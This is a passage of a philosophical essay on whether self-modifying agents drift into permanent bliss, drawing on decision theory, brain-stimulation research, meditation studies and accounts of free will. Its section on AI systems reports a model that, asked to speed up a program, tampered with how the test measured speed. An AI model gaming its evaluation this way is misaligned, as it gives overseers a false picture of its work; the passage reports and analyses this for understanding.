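The proof is short. If the agent loses an amount δ (delta) at step t, discounting shrinks that loss to γ^(t−1) × δ as seen from step 1. At step 1 the agent may lose no more than ε in total, so δ can be as large as ε ÷ γ^(t−1), which grows exponentially with t. The team also constructed an agent whose loss comes very close to this limit.

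If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, the agent's first choice is within 1 per cent of perfect on the ten-point scale. Its possible loss is 0.1 at step 1, about 0.7 at step 20, 2.1 at step 30 and 6.1 at step 40. By step 45 the agent may have lost all 10 units and be acting as badly as possible. A loss of 6 units at step 40 is discounted to less than 0.1 at step 1, so the agent can accept a change that leads to it and still choose almost perfectly by its own discounted standard. The possible loss grows faster for more short-sighted agents, doubling at every step when γ is 0.5.

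Mistaken knowledge has a milder effect. Tětek and his co-authors considered agents with a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or a discount factor that makes them too impatient. If such an agent chooses perfectly given what it knows, its possible loss doesn't grow over time. For example, if its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, it can lose at most 2 × 0.01 ÷ 0.1 = 0.2, whether at step 1 or step 1,000. The error doesn't build up because the agent never adopts a policy it judges to be worse, and its idea of what is good is nearly right.

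The carpenter doesn't closely resemble this second kind of agent, because she also chooses carelessly when she is tired or in pain. If she did resemble it, a wrong estimate of how much her thumb can stand would do her some harm every year, but the dials wouldn't make the harm grow. An agent that both chooses carelessly and has mistaken knowledge can deteriorate exponentially, like the first kind.

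These are limits on the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent would do so badly. Their agent can change itself in any way at any time, and nobody corrects it. They leave open whether an agent that knew it could make mistakes would be more reluctant to modify itself, and point out that its reasoning about its own errors would also contain errors.

Whether the loss matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If it truly cares less about later steps, it has lost at most 0.1 by its own standard and has no reason to object. If it discounts only because the distant future is too hard to plan for, the loss at step 45 is as bad as the same loss today. At 40, the carpenter finds it hard to think about the tables she will build at 70, but she probably doesn't believe they matter less than this year's.

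Under this mathematics, an imperfect agent could drift into obsession or idleness just as well as into bliss. The argument also needs something that pulls the agent towards bliss. Being able to turn up its own pleasure would provide that pull if each increase felt good.

### Bliss without idleness

Victor Argonov, of the Pacific Oceanological Institute in Russia, tried to predict where beings who can reprogram their own motives would end up. Argonov (2014), in *The Pleasure Principle as a Tool for Scientific Forecasting of Human Self-Evolution*, calls his theory *hedodynamics*. He supposes that a single physical quantity in the brain, which he calls comfort or q, corresponds to pleasure when it is positive and to suffering when it is negative, and that it determines all deliberate action. Intelligent beings, he proposes, try to maximise

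Q = (average comfort) × (planning time)

Planning time is how far ahead an animal can predict and plan for its own comfort. It is short in most animals, but in people it can be nearly as long as the rest of their lives, so Q comes close to the total pleasure of a lifetime.

By this formula, a hedonist has good reason not to turn every pleasure dial to 100. Suppose the carpenter could live at 70 for 50 more years, at 90 for 45 because she would be a little less careful, or at 100 for 5 because she would forget to eat. Her total pleasure would be 3,500, 4,050 or 500. She should choose 90 and look for ways to make a higher setting safer.

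Argonov expects self-modifying people to raise their average comfort and lengthen their lives at the same time. If pleasure has a physical maximum, they will eventually reach it. From then on, they can increase Q only by living longer, so they subordinate every other goal to survival. With comfort fixed at 100, each extra year adds 100 to the total. He predicts that such people would program themselves to enjoy peaceful work in medicine, security and energy production. A blissful carpenter, for example, would enjoy spending her days checking the wiring and studying heart disease.

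She would still be in blissful stasis, but busier than she is now. Argonov also expects that some people would stimulate their pleasure permanently and lose all motivation, though he thinks the rational course is to attach pleasure to useful activities. He imagines a wearable machine that gives its owner pleasure whenever she exercises or studies for an exam. The slide through small edits could therefore lead to busy or idle bliss, and anyone who objects to it should say whether they object to the pleasure or to the idleness.

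Argonov's theory has some trouble explaining how the busy version stays busy. He illustrates motivation with a dog that approaches some food and then sees a man with a rod beside it. The dog predicts a beating, its comfort falls below zero as it feels fear, and it runs away. The prediction motivates the dog by changing how it feels now. If the carpenter's comfort stayed at its maximum whatever she predicted, the smell of smoke in the workshop couldn't lower it, and by Argonov's account she would have no reason to get up. He writes that his future people would feel maximal happiness "almost all the time", and the exceptions may keep them alive. They would need moments of slightly lower pleasure to motivate them, as in David Pearce's gradients of well-being.

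Argonov also leaves open whether organisms seek the greatest possible comfort or only avoid negative comfort. If they only avoid negative comfort, beings whose comfort could never fall below zero might do nothing.

The forecast of peace depends on what determines pleasure in the brain, which nobody knows. According to Argonov, if pleasure depends on something like a concentration or a firing rate, it has a natural limit, and the peaceful scenario follows. If it depends on a total amount, such as the quantity of some chemical, someone with a larger brain could feel more pleasure, with no obvious limit. People would then have reason to collect matter and energy without end. He expects this to lead to violent conflict, with fewer and fewer individuals of ever greater size, unless they could merge their minds peacefully.

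He offers this as a hypothesis to be tested, and its central assumption is doubtful. If the carpenter wants her children to be happy, and not only to feel good about them, no single quantity of comfort explains what she does, and maximising Q isn't her goal. The forecast applies to her only if the earlier edits have gradually removed her other aims.

### What would keep the state in place, and what could upset it

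After the tenth edit in the constructed example, the weight on the carpenter's projects is about 0.09. If someone then offered to reverse all the edits, accepting would be a gain of 3.2 by her original values. By her new values, she would lose 10 units of pleasure at a weight of 0.91 and regain 6.5 units for her projects at a weight of 0.09, a net loss of about 8.6. She could refuse without being confused or even especially lazy, because she understands the offer and finds it terrible by her new values.

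So the state is much harder for her to leave by choice than it was to enter. Outside events could still disrupt it: a roof could leak, an implant could wear out, or an infection could spread unnoticed because she feels no pain. An idle agent depends on someone else to deal with such problems, and that helper has to be capable of alarm. Argonov's busy agent looks after itself, so it is safer from accidents and more likely to stay in bliss for a very long time.

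Competition is a more general threat. Sotala's essay describes a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and kept repeating this. The strands that copied themselves fastest took over. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units of genetic code to 220, because it no longer needed to infect anything or build a protective coat. Sotala fears that once technology removes the constraints that made human traits useful, minds that discard those traits may similarly outcompete the ones that keep them.

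This poses a problem for his own account of bliss. A person who can adjust their emotions might drift into perfect satisfaction, but a population of such people would face competition from anyone who declined the edits and went on working, trading and having children. Sotala quotes Nick Bostrom's worry that the most successful minds of the future might do nothing but intense, repetitive drudgery. Competition would favor pleasure only if it made them better workers. Individual choices can thus lead to bliss while competition selects against it, and which prevails depends on whether resources are scarce and whether blissful minds are protected. Competition also takes time, so it might eventually eliminate blissful minds without shortening the bliss of anyone alive today.

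If everyone made the same edits, nobody would be left to notice that something had gone wrong. A commenter on *Utopic Nightmares*, an essay that imagines such a world, warned that a uniform population would be less resilient to change and disease. The author replied that a civilisation might understand its surroundings so well that it had little to fear, or could leave new problems to an artificial general intelligence. In the second case, the bliss would last only as long as the system kept working and its goals still included helping people.

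An agent might also choose to leave a blissful state if it kept some aim that didn't depend on how it felt. *Transparent Minds in Science Fiction* (Matthews, 2023) discusses a partial example from Dennis Taylor's Bobiverse novels, in which a man's brain is turned into software. The simulated man has a switch for strong emotion, and he chooses to turn his feelings back on. The example is only partial because his feelings had been muted, so he gave up no great pleasure, whereas the carpenter in her tenth edit would give up a great deal.

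### Whether the agent has lost anything

It may seem odd to call bliss a loss if the agent approved every change that led to it. *Utopic Nightmares* develops this argument for a whole society. People already change their feelings indirectly, for example by avoiding company that makes them miserable. With better technology they might edit out hatred, and then boredom, which would no longer be useful once new inventions stopped making life better. If life then lacked the excitement of unpredictability, they could edit themselves not to miss it. Parents would want to spare their children disease, then every disadvantage, then anything less than the best possible genes and care. In the end everyone would be perfectly happy and nearly identical.

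The author admits to having felt some horror at this picture, but argues that a reasonably intelligent person from the distant past would also be horrified by the present, and would probably still agree on reflection that life had improved. If we made the change in steps, taking each step might fit our moral values better than refusing it. On this view, we are horrified mostly because we haven't got used to the changes.

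Several readers disagreed. One asked why there should be only one version of the best life, since people seem to enjoy having friends who aren't copies of themselves. The author suggested producing that enjoyment directly. Another reader thought many people value diversity for its own sake, but the author suspected they value it mainly because it is useful.

A third reader called the idea of a final utopia a distraction, but left open whether the series of ever better worlds has an end. To someone living on the street, paradise is a house and a steady job, and to someone with both it is a large house and enough money to retire. People who reach that point mostly find new things to do, because greater wealth and knowledge reveal possibilities they couldn't have imagined before. The author replied that future beings might not care about new experiences at all, but the reader considered such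 beings imaginary aliens and wasn't interested in their values.

The longest exchange was about whether a perfect but unchanging life is a kind of death. One commenter said it is, because he valued creativity for its own sake, and he thought nobody had to run out of things to discover. He gave the example of mathematics, where Kurt Gödel proved that no fixed, finite set of axioms can settle every question, so mathematicians will always need new ideas. The author wondered whether an endless supply of such problems would be any more exciting than calculating more digits of pi, and asked whether the commenter would accept the thrill of discovery directly if the discoveries ran out. The commenter said he would rather die than take a drug that made him happy forever, because it would cut him off from reality.

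Gödel's theorem shows at most that interesting work would remain, not that a blissful mind would be worse off for ignoring that work. The commenter called his position a value judgement, and the author's position is in effect one too. The exchange gives neither a philosophical hedonist nor someone who wants to discover things a reason to change sides.

We can examine the claim about approval without settling what is valuable. In the ten-edit example, the carpenter approves every step, but she judges the later ones by standards that the earlier ones produced. By the weights she starts with, the whole series is not worth making, and she doesn't hold values that would favor all of it until she is well into it. Her later approval would be good evidence if she had reached it by learning something, as people do when they try a new trade and find that they like it. It is poor evidence if the edits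 would have made her approve of almost anything, and a dial that could make her content with bliss could presumably make her just as content with sorting nails.

Her original values have no special authority either. A reader of Sotala's essay asked why we should favour the present, since life now is often hard and later minds might be pleased with what they had become. Sotala agreed that much could be better. A carpenter whose self-contempt kept her from finishing anything might dread losing it, but edit it away a little at a time and be glad afterwards. She would be right to be glad, because her earlier resistance came from a distorted view.

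After removing her self-contempt, she can still notice if her work and friendships have suffered, and change her mind. After the tenth edit in the slide into bliss, she can notice the same things but hardly cares about them. For a hedonist that is no loss, as long as the bliss lasts. Anyone unsure whether hedonism is true has more to lose, because if it turned out to be false, an agent that had gone that far would no longer have much reason to correct the mistake.

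## What happened when animals, patients and AI systems could reach their own reward

Laboratory rats, a few patients with electrodes in their brains and some meditators have been able to produce something like a reward directly. Their control was much cruder than what the carpenter's dials give her, and none of them could rewrite their values at will, so their cases are only a rough guide to where she would end up.

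### Rats with a lever

When James Olds gave a rat brief pulses of current through an electrode in its brain, the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last pulse, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999). Olds and Peter Milner (1954) then put rats in a box with a lever that briefly switched on the current. Four rats with electrodes in the septal area, towards the front of the brain, spent between 75 and 92 per cent of their time pressing the lever while it worked. That fell to between 6 and 21 per cent when the researchers cut the current, so the rats had been pressing to get the current.

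The effect of stimulation depends heavily on where the electrode is placed. In an early survey of 76 points in rats' brains, the rats sought more stimulation at 36 points and avoided it at 11, while stimulating the other 29 had no effect on motivation. Some of Olds's rats pressed a lever up to 5,000 times an hour and continued for 24 hours without rest, according to a textbook caption, Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*.

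Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave rats one hour a day to press one lever for food or another for brain stimulation, with no other chance to eat. Some rats spent so much time on stimulation that they ate too little to live on. But this result depended on the one-hour limit. Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer (1964) gave rats both food and a working stimulation lever around the clock, and the rats stimulated themselves for weeks while still eating and sleeping. The carpenter's situation is more like that of these rats, since she could use her dials all morning and still have time to eat. She also has a trade and a family, whereas a rat in a bare cage has little else to do.

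Minsky feared that people who controlled their own pleasure would enjoy the feeling of success and accomplish nothing. The rats that went hungry support his fear about accomplishing nothing, at least under harsh conditions, but it is much less clear that they were enjoying themselves.

### Wanting and liking

*Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, an essay in favour of abolishing suffering, takes the rats' behaviour as a sign of pleasure that never fades. This seems a natural inference, because people usually work hard for things they enjoy. The essay argues that people tire of food, drink and sex, but that stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres stays exhilarating. It concedes that some researchers think the dopamine system produces desire more than pleasure.

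The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has done the most to separate *wanting*, the pull that makes an animal pursue something, from *liking*, the pleasure it gets. According to *On the physiology of jouissance*, researchers measure wanting in rats by how hard they will work for a reward, and liking by their facial reactions, some of which many species share. Interfering with dopamine did not change rats' positive reactions to the taste of sugar, and raising dopamine in people is not enough to give them pleasure.

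In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge argues that liking depends on a few small, easily disrupted "hotspots", while wanting depends on a large and robust system. He suggests this may be why people have intense desires more often than intense pleasures. It would also make an electrode more likely to produce wanting than liking. In 1991, Berridge and Valenstein tested whether brain stimulation that drove rats to eat also made food more enjoyable. If it did, the rats should have shown more signs of pleasure when they tasted sugar during stimulation. They showed no such increase and, if anything, showed more signs of disgust.

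A later experiment by Berridge and David Nguyen gave a more extreme example of this separation. A rat that gets a shock from a metal rod normally buries the rod under its bedding. *The Erotic Button*, an essay on addiction, describes how a beam of light activated part of the reward system in rats' brains each time they came within 2 centimetres of the rod. The rats touched it, flinched from the shock and touched it again, and some chewed it. They could get the stimulation without a shock by pressing a lever, but they preferred the rod. Once the stimulation stopped, they buried the rod.

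Facial reactions are only indirect evidence of what a rat feels, and an electrode in the right place might produce both wanting and liking. Still, frantic lever-pressing by itself shows only that the rats wanted the current.

The argument about the carpenter depends on her enjoying her stasis. If her pleasure dial were faulty and raised only her wanting, she might spend thirty years in the workshop turning it up without enjoying a single afternoon. Even a philosophical hedonist would consider that a terrible outcome.

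### The woman who could not leave the dial alone

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station for sensation deep in the brain. She got it to relieve pain, the same reason the carpenter wants her dial. According to *The Erotic Button*, a slipped disc had caused agonising pain in her back and legs that drugs, acupuncture and several operations had failed to cure. About four years earlier, surgeons had implanted another electrode, but it stopped working after relieving the pain for six months. The second one also helped for a few months.

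Soon after the operation, she noticed that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations. According to the case report's account, reproduced in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), she kept the current at 75 per cent of its maximum and often added short bursts at full strength, which aroused her but did not bring orgasm. At her worst, she did this all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. She developed an open sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She also tampered with her device to get a stronger current, whereas Brand's volunteer had disconnected a wire to escape a shock.

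She continued even though the stimulation caused episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. Over two years she had frequent attacks of anxiety, felt detached from herself, drank water compulsively and became almost completely inactive. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she demanded it back after a short break.

She called the experience "pleasant discomfort". *The Erotic Button* reports Berridge's view that nobody would sign up for an electrode that felt the way she described. He saw a large gap between an experience that wasn't very pleasant and her intense desire to repeat it. This looks more like wanting than bliss, but the case report calls the response pleasurable, so she probably liked it to some extent.

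The patient's pleas also distinguish her from the carpenter after the tenth edit, who would refuse an offer to undo the edits because by then she cares mostly about pleasure. The patient could still see that the stimulator was ruining her life, and for short periods she acted on that judgement. Her values had survived, but they had too little influence on what she did. So direct access to reward can trap someone without any of the value drift that the argument about small edits relies on.

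Doctors published this single case because it was unusual, so it doesn't show how many people with the same device would behave as she did. io9's *The Curious Case of a Woman Addicted to Her Brain Implant* adds that she was an alcoholic and had sometimes taken more than the recommended dose of her painkillers. Portenoy and colleagues found that, besides arousing her, the current weakened and numbed the left side of her body, raised her stress hormones, and made her worse at verbal tasks but better at spatial ones. Her IQ was 99 before and shortly after the operation, but 88 three years later. *The Erotic Button* attributes the decline to the stimulator, but pain, alcohol and medication could all have contributed.

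Other patients pressed for mixed reasons. In the early 1960s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath let two people stimulate several parts of their own brains. He reported in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* that patients will stimulate some regions very often for reasons other than pleasure. One of them found a button irritating but kept pressing it because it seemed about to bring back a memory. By contrast, Mind Hacks mentions a 2005 case report about a man with Parkinson's disease who grew fond of the morphine-like feeling he got from switching his stimulator off and on.

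### The man who wanted to be a little happier

Matthis Synofzik, a neurologist in Tübingen, met a patient who asked for something much more modest. The 33-year-old man had severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Some years earlier, surgeons had put electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a central part of the reward system, and his symptoms had improved. According to Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, he came to have the implant's battery changed, and Synofzik tried different voltages to find the best setting. The patient rated his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10 at each voltage.

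| Voltage | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | roughly normal | roughly normal |
| 4 | 10 | none |
| 5 | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts, he smiled broadly and said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts, the ecstasy felt almost out of control and his anxiety returned. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts, which would also make the battery last longer. The next day, before going home, he said he felt fine but asked Synofzik to raise the voltage because he wanted to be a "little happier" over the coming weeks.

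Synofzik refused, explaining that permanent rapture might not be healthy and that people should leave room for their moods to rise and fall, so that good events can feel good. The patient gave in and agreed to return for check-ups. He soon stopped coming, and nobody knows what became of him.

In a 2012 paper on the case, Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins argued that doctors need not go beyond a therapeutic setting just because a patient asks, just as heart patients don't decide how to set their pacemakers. They found nothing wrong in principle with using the technique to make people happier, but objected that there was no evidence it would benefit the patient, that it could do serious harm, and that it was very expensive. The device cost about $20,000, and surgery and hospital care another $50,000 to $100,000.

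Lone Frank, who wrote the Nautilus account, objects to the comparison with a pacemaker because few people understand heart rhythms but everyone is an expert on their own mood. She is right about mood, but the patient couldn't tell from ten minutes at 4 volts whether he would still pay his bills after a month. If he had gone home at that setting, he would have been judging its effects while it made everything feel wonderful.

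The patient's request fits part of the argument about small edits. He made it when he felt well, so bad days aren't the only thing that prompts people to raise their mood. Byrnes's account of desire may explain this, because the patient had just discovered how good 4 volts felt. But he asked for only a small increase, and he had already found one setting too high. In his brain, more current eventually brings back anxiety, a limit that the carpenter's dial lacks.

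Patients whose doctors try only to relieve their suffering may not seek anything beyond relief. In 2005, the neurologist Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano published the first study of deep brain stimulation for severe depression, with six patients. They targeted an area of the cortex that seemed overactive in depressed people. When they turned on the current for the first patient, she felt a sudden calm, which vanished when they turned it off. According to Mayberg, the lasting improvement came gradually and involved no euphoria. One woman with a past alcohol problem went home and waited for a high, but never felt one. Mayberg says that she brings people "from minus 10 to 0" and that the rest is up to them.

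Mayberg expects that stimulating the reward system instead would produce people who "demand more and more current". Schlaepfer, who treats depression by stimulating part of that system, told Frank that he had never seen even mild mania in those patients. When the setting was too high, they felt as if they had drunk too much coffee. Both have treated patients who got relief without starting to pursue bliss, which is encouraging for the carpenter. But the doctors chose the settings in these treatments, so the patients had little chance to pursue it, whereas the carpenter chooses her own settings.

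### People who can enter bliss at will

Some meditators say they can reach extreme pleasure without a device. *Jhana* is a Buddhist term for a series of eight states of deep concentration. The first brings intense bodily pleasure, and the next three bring joy, contentment and calm. The last four are more abstract, with a sense of infinite space or of nothingness. In Asterisk's *Manufacturing Bliss*, Nadia Asparouhova describes the basic technique as finding something that causes a pleasant sensation, then concentrating on the sensation until it grows.

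For *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation* (2013), Hagerty, Isaacs and colleagues scanned the brain of a 53-year-old man who had meditated for about 6,000 hours. He compared the first jhana to continuous orgasm, and the second to opening a birthday present and finding exactly what he most wanted. The team didn't scan the first because it made his head move. In the second, activity rose in his nucleus accumbens, the region where Synofzik's patient had his electrodes. Activity fell in areas that deal with movement, sight and hearing, which makes it less likely that he was rocking gently or recalling a happy scene.

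The rise in activity was moderate, although his description was extreme. Hagerty and colleagues suggest that a small reward signal may feel very strong when the rest of the brain is quiet. They also point out that two systems, one using dopamine and the other the body's own opioids, lie too close together in this region for a scan to distinguish, so the scan can't show whether the man liked the state, wanted it or both. He was also the only subject, and he went through the states once in a fixed order, so a single distraction could have changed the results.

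Like Minsky, the researchers reasoned that animals able to reward themselves would die out, and they warned that a meditation could harm people if it weakened their desire to study or work for long-term goals. However, meditators report that the jhana states become easier to reach with practice, whereas drug users need larger doses, and no one had reported withdrawal symptoms from meditating. Less reassuringly, activity in the accumbens had fallen below its resting level by the fifth jhana, possibly because the brain had used up some of its chemical messengers.

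*The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness* (Yang, Potash and colleagues, 2025), the first group study with brain scans, came twelve years later. It compared jhana with two ordinary tasks, counting backwards and remembering the past week, in 20 experts who had meditated for an average of about 20,500 hours. During jhana, the study's index of brain activity rose in sensory areas towards the back of the brain and fell towards the front, including in the orbitofrontal cortex. Part of that region had become more active in Hagerty's subject. The two studies measured activity in different ways, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but the group study doesn't confirm that jhana works by activating the reward system.

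The experts took about 34 minutes on average to go through all eight states and then stopped, unlike an agent stuck in permanent bliss. But they were following a researcher's schedule, and Yang and colleagues did not report whether the experts worked less or saw fewer friends than they used to.

The evidence on people who can reach bliss at will is mostly anecdotal. Astral Codex Ten's *Nick Cammarata on Jhana* discusses an AI researcher who describes jhana as far better than sex, yet has kept his job and social life and often forgets that bliss is an option. The blog's author, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, finds this hard to square with ordinary models of reward. He asks readers how far away a town with free food, sex, concerts and good friends would have to be before they went less than once a week. Most people would put up with a long drive. If Cammarata's description is accurate, he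 likes jhana a great deal but wants it very little, the reverse of Portenoy's patient.

Asparouhova had a similar experience on a retreat run by a company called Jhourney. She had almost no background in meditation, but she entered the first jhana in her first hour of practice. Within two days it had become cloying. She began to slip into it involuntarily and typed "Help!" in her notes. The intensity soon became manageable, but after a few days the state no longer interested her much, and colours and sounds in ordinary life seemed richer. Jay Michaelson, who reached deep jhanas on a two-month retreat in 2008, writes in *What is Meditation For?* that he felt the greatest bliss he could imagine and then thought "now what?" He says the jhanas took some of the magic out of seeking experiences.

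If these accounts are typical, the fourth premise is doubtful, because people in extreme pleasure can get bored with it or leave it to go to the airport. But a self-modifying agent could edit out the boredom. The meditators still had their other motives when they left bliss, while the carpenter has few left by the end of the slide.

The accounts may not be typical either. Suppose 1,000 people learn to enter jhana, and 100 give up work and friends to spend their days in it. If those 100 also stop posting online and answering researchers, a survey of the rest will find that nobody has withdrawn. For centuries, the people who practised jhana most seriously were monks, who had already left ordinary life before they began. Many later Buddhist teachers discouraged the practice because they thought its pleasures would distract students from liberation. They may have seen some students get stuck,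 or disapproved of pleasure itself.

Data from retreats have similar problems. Jhourney says that about 70 per cent of its participants reached a jhana with fewer than 40 hours of practice. Asparouhova and the company analysed 81 of them in *Does meditation experience improve success with the jhanas?* and found that experienced meditators were no more likely to succeed than beginners. All 81 had chosen to go on a retreat to find bliss, and they reported their own meditation experience and what they had felt. Jhourney, which sold them the retreat, also has an interest in the findings. Nelhage (2026) fell into despair on one of its retreats after becoming convinced that the solution to his problems was within reach but that those same problems were keeping him from using it.

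Some sceptics doubt that the bliss exists. One commenter in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Jhanas* notes that thousands of people also claim to talk to the dead, and that a claim about one's inner state is even harder to check. Brain scans show that something unusual happens, but not how good it feels. In July 2026, Fabus, Zerfas and colleagues released an open set of brain-wave recordings that outsiders can analyse (*Electroencephalogram recordings in Jhana states*), although Jhourney's two founders are among the authors. A multi-year study of everyone who learned the technique, including those who lost touch, would be more useful for the question of withdrawal.

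### AI systems

Some AI systems have also tampered with how they are scored, which is what AI researchers mean by wireheading. In 2025, METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, reported that a model asked to make a program run faster had instead interfered with how the test measured the program's speed. Evaluators were still finding such tampering in 2026.

But the score is only a number that software outside the model calculates during training and uses to adjust the model, so that some kinds of behaviour become more likely. The model may never receive this number, and nothing in the process requires it to enjoy a high one. Tampering is good evidence that a system will take a shortcut to whatever its training has favoured, but it is no evidence about whether the system feels pleasure or what it would do if it could control that pleasure.

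In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card, a report on behaviour and safety, for its new Claude models. When two copies of a model talked to each other freely, they usually turned to the subject of consciousness, then to gratitude and cosmic unity, and sometimes ended in strings of symbols or near silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and had not deliberately trained the models to do it. Alexander suggested soon afterwards that each copy had a slight leaning towards spiritual themes, which grew because each reply built on the one before.

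If he is right, the conversations resemble the carpenter's ten edits in one way, because many small steps led to a result that no single step was meant to produce. But the models did not modify themselves. Their underlying settings stayed the same while the text they were responding to grew, and a new conversation would start without that text. Blissful words are also weak evidence of blissful feelings in a system that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, some of it by mystics.

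Anthropic researchers came closer to testing emotional control later in 2025. They asked Claude models to write out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, much as the carpenter can, without a dial, picture a lake while sanding a table. They then measured how strongly the word was represented inside the model. The representation was stronger when they told the model to think about the word than when they told it not to. So the models had some control over their internal states, but it was temporary and concerned what they represented, not how anything felt.

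## Whether valuing free will would stop the drift

The woman with the thalamic electrode sometimes wanted to stop using it and could not. Most people would find that frightening even if the current had felt wonderful, because she had lost control of her life. The carpenter might share that fear and, because she values her free will, make it a rule to refuse any state she could not choose to leave.

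The rule would let her turn down the pain in her thumb, since she can turn it up again whenever she likes. She can also follow it without deciding whether pleasure is the only good. But the rule depends on what "could not choose to leave" means. Philosophers have used "free will" to mean the ability to do otherwise, acting on desires one endorses, or freedom from manipulation. An agent in permanent bliss may have lost one of these and kept the others.

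### The ability to do otherwise

Suppose the carpenter has spent ten years in blissful stasis. The dials still work and the workshop door is unlocked. If she wanted to leave, she would turn every feeling back to 50 and walk out, but bliss has removed her motive to do so. If free will is the ability to do otherwise, she still has it, so her rule would have allowed her to enter this state. The patient with the electrode had the opposite problem, since she had the motive for short periods but couldn't act on it for long.

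The carpenter could make the rule stricter, so that a choice counts as open only if she could bring herself to want it. A person terrified of spiders would pick one up if she wanted to, but she can't bring herself to want to, so it seems wrong to say that she could pick it up. By this standard bliss is a trap, but so is love, because a devoted father can't bring himself to want to abandon his daughter. Yet few people would call him unfree. If the carpenter refused every state that made some choice unthinkable, she could never become attached to anyone.

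John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza suggest a position between these readings in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They hold that people control their actions when those actions come from a process that responds to reasons. The father would move out for a month if he had an illness that could kill his daughter, so his attachment responds to reasons. The carpenter in idle bliss wouldn't get up for a fire or for a call from her children. She could refuse any state in which good reasons to leave would no longer move her. But after enough edits she would hardly care about her children, and by her new values their call wouldn't be a good reason to leave. This version of the rule works only if she decides now what counts as a good reason and asks whether her later self would respond to it.

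In 1969, Harry Frankfurt questioned the principle that a person is morally responsible for an act only if he could have done otherwise. In his counterexamples, as the philosopher P. S. Greenspan describes them, someone decides for his own reasons, unaware that something else would have brought about the same act anyway. Suppose a neighbour has secretly rigged the carpenter's dials to spring back to 100 if she ever reaches for them. She never does, so the rigging has no effect. She could not have left, yet staying seems to be as much her own decision as it would be with ordinary dials. The example is about responsibility, so she can accept it and still want to be able to leave, but it suggests that this ability isn't what makes a choice her own.

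### Acting on desires one endorses

Frankfurt gave his own account of free will in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A *second-order desire* is a desire about which desires to have or act on. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Ted Sider defines a person's *will* as the desire that actually produces her action, and a *second-order volition* as her wish that a particular desire be her will.

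Frankfurt compares two drug addicts. One hates his craving and wants a different desire to move him, which is a second-order volition, but the craving always moves him instead. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, doesn't care which of his desires moves him. Neither has free will, the first because his will conflicts with his second-order volition, and the second because he has no second-order volition for his will to match.

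On this account, the carpenter's rule would do some good. It would forbid the position of the unwilling addict, which the patient with the electrode was often in. It would also forbid one route down Schwitzgebel's slope, in which the carpenter becomes a wanton by turning down her guilt and her concern for the future until she no longer minds which desires she acts on.

The rule fails when she edits her second-order desires too. Suppose she has turned up her pleasure until she wants to sit in the workshop all day, and she is ashamed of wanting it. She could turn the pleasure back down, or she could remove her wish to be industrious, so that she wants to sit there and wants to want it. Her desires at the two levels would then match, as Frankfurt requires. He says a match by luck doesn't count, because a person exercises free will in securing the match, but she would have secured this one herself.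 By this measure, any edit that ends an inner conflict makes her freer, whichever desire it removes.

Frankfurt's third addict, the willing addict, is closer to the carpenter's case. He is delighted with his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. Frankfurt says that he takes the drug of his own free will, although his will isn't free, because he would still act on the craving if he stopped endorsing it. The carpenter has an advantage over him while her dials work, because she could give herself different desires if she came to want them. So a rule built on Frankfurt's account would require her to keep the dials in good repair, but would otherwise let her stay in bliss for ever.

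She might add a third-order desire never to edit her second-order ones, but she could presumably use a dial to change that too, and any fourth-order desire she added to protect it. Frankfurt thought people end such a series by committing themselves decisively to one desire, and that the commitment extends to all the higher levels. This seems true of people, who can't adjust how committed they feel, but such a commitment wouldn't help an agent who could turn it down with a dial.

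### Whether someone can manipulate herself

Suppose the neighbour had secretly set all the carpenter's pleasant feelings to 100 overnight, and she woke up content and pleased to be content. She would endorse her desires, but hardly anyone would say she was living freely. How she came to have those desires seems to matter. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Andreas Mogensen uses "autonomy" to mean a capacity for self-government that lets others credit a person as the author of her own thoughts and actions. He adds that internal obstacles can subvert this capacity in beings like us, which means the threat need not come from another person.

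People manipulate themselves in small ways. Minsky kept himself awake by imagining a rival, and some people set their clocks ten minutes fast. These tricks work because the person half forgets setting them up, and they seem harmless because she would approve if she remembered.

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the philosopher Alfred Mele holds, roughly, that a person lacks autonomy over a value if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her control over her own mind and she cannot in practice get rid of it. He makes an exception if she arranged the bypassing herself, as when someone pays a hypnotist to give her a distaste for cigarettes. By this standard the drift looks free, since the carpenter set every dial herself.

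But she probably didn't arrange the result. In the ten-edit example she agreed to ten small comforts, and nobody asked her whether she was willing to lose interest in furniture. A doctor would deceive a patient if he gave her a weekly pill and truthfully told her that each one would help her sleep, but didn't mention that ten of them would change what she cares about. What the carpenter cares about changes too, but no one kept anything from her. Her case is more like an accident than a manipulation, and people don't author their accidents in the way they author their plans.

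If free will means freedom from manipulation, the carpenter can refuse any edit if she doesn't understand how it would affect her later judgement. This would probably stop most careless drift, but it wouldn't stop an agent that foresaw the whole series of edits and wanted the end result.

### Mill on giving freedom up

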